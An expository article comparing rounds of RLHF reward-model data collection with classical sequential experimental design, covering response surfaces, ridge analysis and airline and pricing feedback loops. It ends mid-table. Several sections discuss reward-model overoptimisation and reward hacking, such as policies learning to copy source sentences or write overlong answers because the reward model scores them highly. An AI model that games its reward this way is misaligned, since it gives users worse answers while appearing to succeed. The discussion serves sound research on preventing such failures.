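# What classical sequential design of experiments teaches about collecting reward-model data in rounds

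## The repeated labelling loop and the vocabulary of experimental design

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. They collect these judgments, or labels, fit a *reward model* that predicts them, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They often repeat the cycle, with new answers and new labels each time.

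Statisticians have worked on a similar cycle since the 1950s. A chemical engineer who wants a higher yield from a reaction runs a few batches at different temperatures and times, fits an equation to the yields, moves the plant towards the settings with the highest predicted yield, and measures again. The *design of experiments* is the study of how to choose such measurements, and its branches of response surface methodology, optimal design and adaptive sampling cover how to choose them in stages.

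Both loops can fail when the fitted model has a peak where the real process has none. The next measurements then cluster around that peak, and nobody takes the measurement that would expose the error. Experimenters guard against this by making some runs away from the apparent best settings, repeating runs, testing whether the model fits, and checking a predicted optimum with fresh runs before adopting it. Which of these precautions would stop RLHF from settling on an optimum that exists only in a badly fitting reward model, and where does the comparison with a chemical plant fail?

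### One round, step by step

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In each round, the developer samples two answers to each prompt in a batch, and a labeller picks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and published 64,832 comparisons. Each label records which summary the labeller preferred, but not by how much.

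The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the labels, developers assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Under it, the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

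Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it until the collected labels are as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P over those labels. When the reward model scores two answers 1 apart, −log P is 0.31 for a label that favours the higher-scored answer and 1.31 for a label that favours the other.

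The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written with statisticians in mind, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Classical design theory can therefore be applied in this case.

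The last step trains the policy to score well. Without a brake, training would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd, so developers charge it for moving away from the starting policy π₀. In the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used, the quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's answers y to prompts x, is

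R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, which measures, in nats, how far the policy π has moved from its start, and λ is the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and keeps them close to the kind of text on which they had trained the reward model.

The policy that maximises R multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales, so the size of the KL penalty, λ, matters a great deal. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with a score gap of 1. At λ = 1 the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. At λ = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. Labellers would still choose the other answer 27 times in 100, but the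 policy will hardly ever produce it, so the next round's data, collected from that policy, will not correct the gap if it was an error.

### Why developers repeat the round

The labels in the first round cover answers from the starting policy. Optimisation then makes answers that were rare or absent in that sample more likely, and the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. Ziegler and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and tried to fix it by collecting *on-policy data*, meaning labelled answers drawn from the current policy, and refitting the reward model 19 times during a training run.

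On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the same number of labels from the starting model. The margin was 64% to 36% in the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71%, and on news articles it was 65% to 35%. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, on-policy labels made no difference. This evidence is fairly thin, because in the same table labellers preferred the policy trained on 30,000 Reddit labels to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases, which Ziegler and colleagues attribute to noise.

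Collecting labels continuously was also hard to manage. By the time anyone identified a careless labeller, some of that person's work had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches: sample, label, fit the reward model, freeze it, optimise the policy, then sample again. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach and refitted the reward model each time on all the labels gathered so far. One such cycle is a *round*. Statisticians know the problem in a similar form, and Liu and colleagues call the choice of comparisons under a limited labelling budget a sequential design problem.

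### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* occurs when a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this by optimising policies to different degrees against an early reward model and having labellers compare the resulting summaries with ones written by people. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less and less with further optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

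That was a single curve for a single reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurement. Human labels were too expensive for as many curves as Gao and colleagues wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This *gold reward model* labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each one and tracked the gold model's score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

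They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, involves no training of the policy: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 costs about 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

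α governs the early gains and β the rate at which they erode. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the score falls more slowly, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, so it is better supported than most curves fitted only to existing data.

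Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that if k rounds each cover a distance d/k, with the same α and β every time, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher than after a single round covering d. If α and β did stay the same, the best attainable score would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which cannot go on for long. They expected the formula to break down at some k and left the test to others. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later simulated four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and found that the gains shrank.

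Later work has revised parts of this account. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, so omitting the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularization mostly outperforms the KL penalty, by the widest margin when the reward model is weak.

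Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the number of labels, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Optimizing beyond about log M nats brings no further gain and may do harm, and ten times as many labels raise that limit by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), but plain log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without any knowledge of the rewards. In a repeated loop, each round's pairs depend on earlier labels, and the paper leaves that case open.

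### The experimenter's terms

A *design* is the choice of which points to measure and how often. A classic example from the statistician Harold Hotelling shows how much this choice can affect precision. Someone has eight objects, a pan balance with a random error, and time for eight weighings. Weighing each object alone leaves each estimate with the full error variance of the balance. Putting all eight objects on the balance every time, in a well-chosen pattern of left and right pans, cuts that variance to an eighth with the same number of weighings. In RLHF the points are pairs of answers, and a preference label, like a balance reading, carries information only about a difference.

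The *exploration budget* is the share of measurements used to learn about options other than those that currently look best. Exploring reduces output immediately, since a plant running at unpromising settings makes less product, and it helps later only if the current estimates are wrong.

A *replicate* is a repeated, independent measurement at the same point. If two batches at the same temperature and time yield 78% and 81%, no equation in temperature and time can account for the difference. Statisticians call noise estimated from such repeats alone *pure error*, and it is useful because it doesn't depend on any fitted model. *How is error partitioned into pure error, curvature, and lack-of-fit*, a help page for the statistical software Minitab, divides the leftover error of a fitted equation into pure error and parts that point to a fault in the equation. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent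 to a replicate is a second labeller's verdict on the same pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers each to see how often people agreed.

The industrial version of the loop is standard teaching material. The course notes *Response Surfaces* describe running a small local experiment, estimating the slope, moving uphill and repeating. NIST, the US standards agency, teaches the same loop using the yield of a chemical process as its example.

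| Industrial experiment | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions, such as temperature and time | Policy |
| Yield | Human preference |
| Fitted surface | Reward model |
| One experiment and the move that follows it | One round |
| Limit on how far to move before measuring again | KL penalty |
| Second batch at the same settings | Second label on the same pair |
| Runs away from the current best settings | Labels on answers that the current policy rarely gives |
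| Confirmation run: fresh batches at the predicted optimum | Fresh human judgments of the new policy's answers |

The match in the first row is loose. An engineer sets two or three dials and knows their values. A policy spreads probability over a vast number of possible texts, so nobody can list the "settings" at which the reward model has data.

### Three sources of a false optimum

A reward model trained on too few labels can peak in the wrong place. Chance raises some scores and lowers others, and optimisation favours answers whose scores were raised. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the score equals the true value plus independent noise. If value and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this noise can make the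 gains smaller than predicted without making the policy worse. Collecting more labels, on new or repeated pairs, fixes the problem.

*Misfit* is the systematic error that remains because the reward model cannot represent the truth, or because its training data left out the relevant region. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the labelled data. The reward model extends the rule to answers of any length, and the policy learns to write overlong answers. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this type to cause most of the downturn in their curves, though they did not isolate them. A similar error appears in the 2020 summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model Stiennon and colleagues tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. More labels of the old kind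 only make the reward model fit the wrong rule more precisely. Labels from the missing region can fix misfit caused by a gap in the data, but if the reward model lacks the capacity to express the right rule, developers need a different model. A lack-of-fit test, which checks whether a model's errors exceed what pure error can explain, can reveal misfit, but only where there are measurements.

The remaining source is the labels themselves, which may measure the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues wanted good summaries and told their labellers to penalise inaccuracy. Their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, which made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Copied sentences are usually true, and a hurried labeller can quickly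 check for copying, so the labels rewarded it. The reward model had captured what the labellers did, so neither more labels from the same people nor a better-fitting reward model would have moved the optimum. Replicate labels would have agreed with one another and falsely suggested that nothing was wrong. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot reproduce this failure because they define the gold score as the truth, a limitation that Gao and colleagues state. Ziegler and colleagues measured the copying without preference labels, by counting the summary sentences that also appeared in the source.

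## Raising the yield of a chemical process in small steps

When George Box started work as a statistician at the British chemical company ICI in 1948, he suggested that designed experiments might make its processes more efficient. The chemists and engineers replied that they had tried that and it hadn't worked. Their approach had been to run one very large experiment, planned in advance to cover every factor anyone thought important across its whole plausible range. After a few runs, they would realise that they should be using much higher temperatures and pressures, or studying factors that were not on the list, and the experiment would peter out. In *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, Box (1999) blamed these failures on planning the whole investigation when the experimenters knew least.

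Results at ICI usually came back within days or even hours, so nobody needed to plan that far ahead. Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson developed a method in which the results of each small group of runs determine where to make the next. In *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951), they recommended it for other fields "where experimentation is sequential and the error fairly small". RLHF meets the first condition but is far from meeting the second. When two answers' scores differ by 1, labellers prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, which is only 23 points above an even split. A single label, counted as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 44 points, so developers need many labels to make up for the imprecision of each one.

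### Nine runs and a plane

NIST's *Single response* applies the method to a process whose yield, in percent, depends mainly on temperature and reaction time. The plant runs at 200 °C and 200 minutes, and safety rules limit it to 50–250 °C and 150–500 minutes. The engineer makes one run at each of the four combinations of 170 or 230 °C with 150 or 250 minutes, a layout called a *factorial experiment*. The engineer also makes five runs at the current settings, called *centre points*.

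To put degrees and minutes on a common scale, the engineer codes them as x₁ = (temperature − 200)/30 and x₂ = (time − 200)/50, so that the four corners lie at ±1. A smooth surface looks nearly flat over a small enough region, so the engineer fits a plane by least squares:

predicted yield = 40.64 − 1.29·x₁ + 11.14·x₂

In this small region, longer reactions gave much more product and temperature made little difference. But a plane has no peak, so its highest prediction always lies at the edge of the region the engineer allows. Over the whole permitted region, the highest prediction is an impossible yield of 114%, at 50 °C and 500 minutes. Box and Wilson's method avoids this error by using the plane only to choose a direction.

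### Testing the plane with repeated runs

Before following the plane anywhere, the engineer checks that it describes the region where the runs were made. The centre points make this possible. Write y_ij for the j-th run at setting i, ȳ_i for the average of the runs at that setting and ŷ_i for the value on the plane. Each run's error then has two parts:

y_ij − ŷ_i = (y_ij − ȳ_i) + (ȳ_i − ŷ_i)

The first part is scatter between runs at identical settings, and the second is the gap between the average and the plane. On squaring both sides and adding up over all runs, the cross terms vanish, because at each setting the deviations from the average sum to zero. With n_i runs at setting i, this leaves

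Σ(y_ij − ŷ_i)² = Σ(y_ij − ȳ_i)² + Σ n_i(ȳ_i − ŷ_i)²

The left side is the total squared error of the plane. On the right, the first sum is the pure error and the second is the *lack of fit*. For N runs at k different settings and an equation with p coefficients, the test compares the two after dividing each by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information in it:

F = [lack of fit / (k − p)] / [pure error / (N − k)]

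If the plane is right, top and bottom both estimate the variance of the noise, as SAS's *Introduction to Response Surface Experiments* explains, and F should be near 1. If the true surface bends away from the plane, the top grows and the bottom stays the same. The engineer's nine runs give these figures:

| Setting | Runs | Average yield | Yield on the plane | Runs × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 °C, 150 min | 1 | 32.79 | 30.79 | 3.98 |
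| 230 °C, 150 min | 1 | 24.07 | 28.21 | 17.13 |
| 170 °C, 250 min | 1 | 48.94 | 53.08 | 17.13 |
| 230 °C, 250 min | 1 | 52.49 | 50.49 | 3.98 |
| 200 °C, 200 min | 5 | 41.50 | 40.64 | 3.68 |

The last column adds up to 45.9, with 5 − 3 = 2 degrees of freedom. The five centre runs ranged from 29.7% to 48.3%, and their squared deviations add up to 224.7, with 9 − 5 = 4 degrees of freedom. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives F = 22.96/56.16 = 0.41. If the plane were right and the noise normally distributed, F would be at least that large 69% of the time.

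NIST further splits the lack of fit into *curvature* and *interaction*, neither of which is close to significant here. To measure curvature, it compares the average yield at the corners with the average at the centre points. If the surface were a plane, the two averages would differ only by noise. Interaction means that the effect of time depends on the temperature.

That result is weak evidence, because the noise was large and there were only five repeats. The corner and centre averages differed by 1.9 percentage points, but they would have had to differ by about 14 for the curvature test to reach the usual 5% level against pure error. The test could have detected only strong curvature near the current settings, and it gives no information about 400 minutes.

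### Measuring along the path

The plane rises fastest, for a given distance in coded units, in the direction of *steepest ascent*. Along it, each factor changes in proportion to its slope, so for every extra 50 minutes the engineer lowers the temperature by about 3.5 °C.

The plane accounts for 65% of the variation in the nine yields (R² = 0.65), which NIST calls quite low, warning that the direction is "not very reliable". Another nine runs would give different slopes and so a different direction. NIST mentions a formula by Box and Norman Draper for a cone of directions compatible with the data. Gramacy's textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* derives a version of this formula. For these nine runs, that version gives a 95% cone reaching 47° to either side of the estimated path, and the data do not show whether the temperature should go up or down.

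The direction also depends on the coding. If the engineer had treated 60 °C, instead of 30 °C, as comparable to 50 minutes, the same slopes would have given a drop of 14 °C for every 50 minutes. NIST suggests shorter steps or more runs in the original region when the direction is poor. The engineer chooses steps of 50 minutes and makes one run at each.

| Time (min) | Temperature (°C) | Yield predicted by the plane | Measured yield |
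|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 196.5 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
| 300 | 193.0 | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| 350 | 189.5 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 400 | 186.0 | 85.8 | 72.3 |
| 450 | 182.5 | 97.1 | 72.1 |

The engineer stops after two results below the best. The drop from 75.6 to 72.3 is less than half the standard deviation of the repeated runs, so it doesn't locate the peak. But the plane predicted a gain of another 11 points at each step, and two steps without any gain are harder to explain by noise.

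Fitted planes sometimes extrapolate well. In an example from Gramacy, engineers wanted a plasma to etch circuits faster, and a plane fitted to eight runs predicted rates of 854, 949 and 1,044 at three steps along its path. The measured rates were 845, 950 and 1,040, even though the last step was three times as far out as the original runs in one of the two factors. Neither plane had shown significant lack of fit near its starting point, and the engineers learned how far each one held by making runs further out.

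A round of RLHF differs most from the classical procedure at this step. The developer often moves the policy a long way before anyone labels the new answers, so the reward model determines both the direction and the distance, as if the engineer had set the plant to 450 minutes because of a predicted 97% yield. The closest equivalent to the engineer's five runs is Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of policies optimised to different degrees.

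### A new experiment at the best point

The engineer next repeats the whole experiment around the best settings so far, 189.5 °C and 350 minutes. The five new centre runs average a 72.0% yield, below the 75.6% that had made these settings look best. Such a drop is likely because the highest of five noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, which is why a confirmation run is needed.

The second experiment also corrects the direction. Time now has a slope of only 1.6, while temperature, which had seemed to matter little, has a slope of −11.1. The corner with the highest yield, 77.3%, was at 159.5 °C and 400 minutes. Continuing along the first path would never have shown this, because that path changed the temperature by only 3.5 °C per step.

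This time there are signs of curvature. The centre runs average 12.3 points more than the corners, as they would near a peak. NIST gives the curvature a p-value of 5.4% and moves on to a curved model. Testing the same gap against pure error alone gives a p-value just under 5%, and testing curvature and interaction together gives 8%. With a strict 5% cutoff, the engineer would move on to a curved model only if using the pure-error test.

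Box had little patience with such rules at this stage. If there was a 50% chance of a crock of gold behind the next tree, he asked, why not go and look? In an exploratory loop, a wrong move wastes a few runs, and the next measurements usually reveal it. The argument is weaker when the policy changes a lot before the next measurements.

### Fitting a curved surface

NIST recommends a second-order equation once following the fitted plane brings no further improvement or the plane shows lack of fit. This equation adds a squared term for each factor and a product term for each pair of factors, for a total of 6 coefficients with two factors and 15 with four. Estimating the squared terms requires at least three levels of each factor, so the engineer adds runs further out along each axis to the existing corner and centre points.

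Unlike a plane, a second-order surface can have a peak, but the peak can be false. In one of Gramacy's examples, with two factors each varied between −1 and +1, every coefficient was highly significant. Yet the fitted surface peaked at (−5.2, −2.7), far outside the experimental region, with a predicted response of 71 compared with 50 at the centre. Gramacy says the experimenter should clearly move in that direction, but that it would be foolish to go all the way. In another example, the estimated peak was well inside the region and the surface explained 84% of the variation, but the 95% confidence region for the peak's location covered nearly the whole experimental region.

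Box and Liu (1998), in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, took a paper helicopter through the full sequence to make it fly longer. They began with 16 designs that varied eight features, dropping each four times. Flights averaged 2.23 seconds. Steepest ascent towards longer wings and a smaller body raised the average to 3.47 seconds at the third of five steps, after which it fell. A second experiment and a second path raised it to about 3.70 seconds. Box and Liu later found that they had miscalculated the second path after accidentally switching some runs. They judged that the mistake had made little difference and remarked that errors in this kind of procedure tend to correct themselves.

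They fitted a second-order equation in four factors around the new best point. There was weak evidence of lack of fit, but they went ahead because the fitted effects were large compared with the noise. The fitted surface was a saddle, not the peak they had expected. It fell away in three directions and rose both ways along the fourth. They built and flew 16 helicopters along that line, and in both directions flight times rose above 4 seconds and then fell farther out. An experimenter who had assumed a single peak would have missed the best design in at least one direction. Because the fit was slightly suspect, the evidence for these two designs comes from the flights.

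### Ridge analysis

A second-order surface may have its peak far away, or no peak at all. *Ridge analysis* deals with this by finding the best predicted point at each distance from the centre of the experiment and checking how uncertain the prediction is there. Write the fitted surface as

ŷ(x) = b₀ + xᵀb + xᵀBx

where x lists the coded settings, b holds the slopes and the matrix B holds the curvatures and interactions. The best point at distance R maximises ŷ subject to xᵀx = R². Adding the constraint with a multiplier μ and setting the derivatives to zero gives

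x = −½(B − μI)⁻¹b

where I is the identity matrix. For a maximum, μ must be larger than the largest eigenvalue of B, which measures how fast the surface bends upwards in its most upward-bending direction. A large μ keeps x near the centre, and lowering μ lets it move out. The multiplier also has a direct meaning: it is the gain in predicted response per unit of squared distance.

Gramacy applies this to a chemical conversion with four factors and 25 runs. That is few runs for estimating the 15 coefficients of the second-order equation, and only two coefficients besides the constant are significant at the 5% level. The experiment varied no factor by more than 1.4 from the centre.

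| Distance R | Best predicted conversion | Standard error | Prediction minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 8.3 | 23.6 |
| 1.0 | 50.6 | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| 1.4 | 55.6 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| 1.7 | 59.9 | 12.5 | 35.0 |
| 2.0 | 64.6 | 16.5 | 31.5 |

The last column peaks at about 1.4, at the edge of the experiment. Beyond that, the predictions keep improving, but the column falls because the uncertainty grows faster than the predicted gain. Gramacy advises making more runs around the peak before going further.

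Even these standard errors are too optimistic. They measure how far noise could have shifted the coefficients, assuming the true surface is second-order. If it isn't, the coefficients are also biased. The formula leaves out this bias, and the choice of runs can only partly guard against it.

### The KL penalty as a ridge analysis

Optimising a policy under a KL penalty has the same mathematical form. For a given penalty λ, the policy that maximises R(x, y) on average also has the highest average reward-model score of any policy at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Lowering λ moves the best policy outwards, just as lowering μ moves the best settings outwards. λ is the extra score gained per extra nat of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' curves of gold score against distance correspond to running the plant at successive points along the ridge path and recording the true yield.

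A developer usually lacks the column of standard errors. In the classical case, the standard error at a new point x is calculated from the design as s·√(xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x), where s is the estimated noise, the rows of X are the measured points, and every point is written out with its squares and products. The formula requires at least as many independent measurements as coefficients. Gao and colleagues' smallest reward model had 3 million parameters and about 90,000 training labels. In an ordinary regression with those numbers, XᵀX has no inverse, so the developer must estimate uncertainty some other way.

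Adding factors also makes the estimated direction of ascent less accurate. Suppose the engineer's first experiment had included 100 more factors with no effect on the yield, each slope estimated with the same standard error as the slopes for temperature and time. The errors in those 100 slopes would add up, and the estimated direction would typically be about 70° from the true one. Reward models evidently do much better than their parameter counts suggest, since Gao and colleagues' models needed only a few thousand labels to beat chance. But there are still far more ways for a policy to move towards a high score that the data do not support than there are for a chemical plant.

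The two distances also differ in how well they limit uncertainty. In the engineer's first experiment, if the noise has variance σ², the variance of a prediction at distance R is σ²(1/9 + R²/4) in every direction, so limiting the distance limits the uncertainty. Limiting KL divergence doesn't guarantee this. A policy that always uses one of two equally likely synonyms at ten places in an answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting policy. So does a policy that always gives a kind of answer that the starting policy gave once in 1,024 tries. Labellers will have seen plenty of both synonyms but may never have seen the rare kind of answer. KL divergence is also an average over prompts, so a policy can change completely on a few of them and still have a low average. This may partly explain why the KL penalty stopped Gao and colleagues' policies earlier on the curve without raising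 the curve.

On one point KL divergence has the advantage. It doesn't depend on anybody's choice of units, whereas the engineer's path changes with the coding.

### Evolutionary operation

Everything so far assumes that someone can interrupt production to experiment. Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed a version for plants that have to keep producing. The plant's own staff would run it, because technical specialists were scarce. He argued that a plant should generate both a product and information on how to improve it.

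The staff vary the settings around their current values in a simple factorial pattern and repeat the pattern many times. According to a textbook chapter from O'Reilly, the changes are kept very small so that they don't disrupt production or, with luck, increase the share of faulty product. Their effects are therefore too small to distinguish from noise in one cycle, but according to Pharmaceutical Technology, a large amount of data compensates for this. When the averages show a clear improvement in some direction, the staff move the centre of the pattern in that direction and start again.

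Small changes require many more runs. If the engineer in NIST's example had varied temperature by 6 °C and time by 10 minutes, a fifth of the original changes, the effects would have been about a fifth as large. Measuring them with the same relative precision would take 25 times as many runs, or 100 at the corners instead of 4. A plant that makes a batch every few hours anyway can do that many.

*Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) describes the trade-off behind the method: an experimenter must perturb a process to optimise it, but will never optimise it if every run is used for perturbation. The paper attributes the method's popularity in industry to its extreme simplicity, but notes that it has succeeded mostly on simple problems whose only constraints are limits on each setting.

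A developer does something similar when they sample two answers from the current policy and ask which is better. Random sampling provides the variation, and both answers are usually good enough to show to a user. But plant staff choose the size of the variation and maintain it for as long as the method runs. In RLHF the variation shrinks as optimisation succeeds, as in the earlier example of two answers at λ = 0.1, and developers would need an exploration budget to restore it.

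Evolutionary operation is limited too, because small changes around the current settings can show which direction raises the yield, but not whether a better region lies beyond settings with lower yields.

### How much judgement the method needs

In 1999, Box listed twelve key ideas from the 1951 paper and marked the points that had called for "judgement and informed guesswork". The engineer in NIST's example also had to use judgement, choosing the two factors, the size of the changes, the coding, the step length, when to stop and the p-value at which to abandon the fitted plane. NIST presents its flow chart as a guideline and advises against automating the procedure so far that the experimenter has no say. Few RLHF pipelines could give a person a say at every step, because a policy update involves far more choices than anyone could review.

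The method can fail on some surfaces, however carefully the experimenter makes these choices. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, a 1950s conference paper republished as Box (1991), Box invited his audience to play a game in which they would choose a strategy for exploring an unknown surface and he would then choose a surface to defeat it. He would choose a surface with many bumps against steepest ascent, and an exponential surface against a second-order fit. Even measuring at every point of a grid would fail on a flat plane with a single point sticking out of it.

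Box answered that experimenters still succeed because they can change their approach as they learn. He advised starting with the simplest model and choosing runs that would show when it was no longer good enough. In the chemical examples, centre points serve this purpose. A preference dataset with only one label per pair has no replicates, so it provides no estimate of pure error for detecting an inadequate model.

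The chemist also faces no adversary, whereas optimising a policy comes closer to Box's game. The optimiser searches an enormous range of texts for whatever the reward model scores highest, and if a single point sticks out of the plane, a strong enough optimiser is likely to find it.

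## Airline seats and prices: refitting a wrong model to the data it produces

In NIST's example, the engineer's plane was badly wrong about distant settings, and the next few runs exposed the error. Refitting does not always correct a model this way. Airlines forecast demand from past ticket sales, and those sales depend on which tickets the airline chose to offer. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, 2006) showed that an airline that keeps refitting a wrong model can make steadily worse decisions. Yet a seller who keeps refitting a wrong model of how demand depends on price can end up charging exactly the right price. The outcome depends on how the seller varies its decisions between fits and on whether the model can represent the effect of that variation.

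### The spiral-down effect

Airlines often sell identical seats at a high fare and a low fare. The number of seats they hold back for people who will pay the high fare is called the *protection level*. Once only that many seats are left, they stop selling low-fare tickets.

A standard formula, Littlewood's rule, sets the level. Suppose ℓ seats are left and somebody asks for a cheap ticket. Selling it brings in the low fare f₂ for certain. Refusing brings in the high fare f₁, but only if at least ℓ high-fare customers turn up. Balancing the two gives

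P(high-fare demand ≤ ℓ) = 1 − f₂/f₁

With fares of 1 and 0.7, the right side is 0.3, so the airline should set the number of protected seats to the 30th percentile of high-fare demand.

In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example with 100 seats and these two fares. The revenue manager believes that about 75 low-fare customers will try to book first, followed by about 75 high-fare customers. Littlewood's rule then gives a protection level of 70. In fact, the first 50 or so customers will pay only the low fare. The next 50 prefer the low fare but will pay the high one if low-fare tickets are gone, and the last 50 buy only high-fare tickets. So about 100 people would pay the high fare if they had to, and the best protection level is 95.

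If exactly 50 customers of each kind turned up, the airline would get these results:

| Protection level | Low-fare tickets sold | High-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 98.5 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 91 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 82 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

A manager who used the wrong model once and then left the protection level at 70 would lose about 8% of the revenue available at 95. The manager in this example instead re-estimates high-fare demand after every flight from the number of high-fare tickets sold. In every row of the table, that number equals the protection level, because customers fill all the protected seats. When demand varies at random, sales sometimes fall below the protection level, but they cannot exceed it as long as the cheap tickets sell out.

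Littlewood's rule sets the level that high-fare demand exceeds on 70% of flights. Judging by the sales figures, demand hardly ever exceeds the current level, so the manager lowers it. More cheap tickets go on sale, the flexible customers buy them, high-fare sales fall, and the manager lowers the level again. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated this ten times from a starting level of 100, and the level drifted to its worst possible value, at which the airline sells cheap tickets until the plane is full.

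More data from the same process would not help this manager, and neither would a confirmation run, because at a protection level of 40 the model forecasts about 40 high-fare sales and about 40 occur. A test of fit on the whole history might help, since the model treats high-fare demand as independent of the protection level and the two have fallen together. But the manager could easily attribute the decline in demand to a weakening market. To tell the explanations apart, the airline would have to protect more seats on a few randomly chosen flights and see whether they sold at the high fare.

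Counting the people who asked for a high-fare ticket after the flight was full would also help in this example. At a level of 70, the manager would count about 100 high-fare customers instead of 70, and would raise the level. However, Kleywegt and colleagues warn that the spiral can also occur with these uncapped counts, because they still miss flexible customers who have already bought cheap tickets.

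### A wrong line that leads to the right price

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, begin with George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. They consider a seller with one product and no competitors. On average, the seller sells D(p) units per period at price p, so the average revenue is V(p) = p·D(p). The seller does not know D and assumes it is a straight line, a − b·p, when it is really a curve. The seller repeats three steps:

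1. Charge the current best guess p for n periods, then a slightly different price p + δ for another n periods.
2. Fit the line to these sales by least squares.
3. Take the price that would maximise revenue if the line were right, which is a/(2b), as the next best guess.

If a/(2b) lies outside the range of allowed prices, the seller uses the nearest allowed price.

To see why this works, ignore the noise. The line then passes through both observed points, so its slope is nearly that of the true demand curve at p:

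b = −[D(p + δ) − D(p)]/δ ≈ −D′(p)

a = D(p) + b·p

Substituting these into a/(2b) gives

next price ≈ p/2 − D(p)/(2D′(p)) = p + [D(p) + p·D′(p)]/(2|D′(p)|)

The expression in square brackets is V′(p), the slope of the true revenue curve. The seller raises the price when this slope is positive and lowers it when the slope is negative, so the price stops changing only where V′(p) = 0, at the true optimum. Refitting the wrong model therefore has the same effect as steepest ascent, with the model also determining the length of each step.

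One of Besbes and Zeevi's examples has the true demand curve D(p) = e^(−p/2), for which the best price is 2. The formula becomes p/2 + 1, so every refit halves the distance to the best price. Starting from 4.5, a seller with noiseless data and a very small δ would do as follows:

| Refits so far | Price | Share of the best possible revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 64% |
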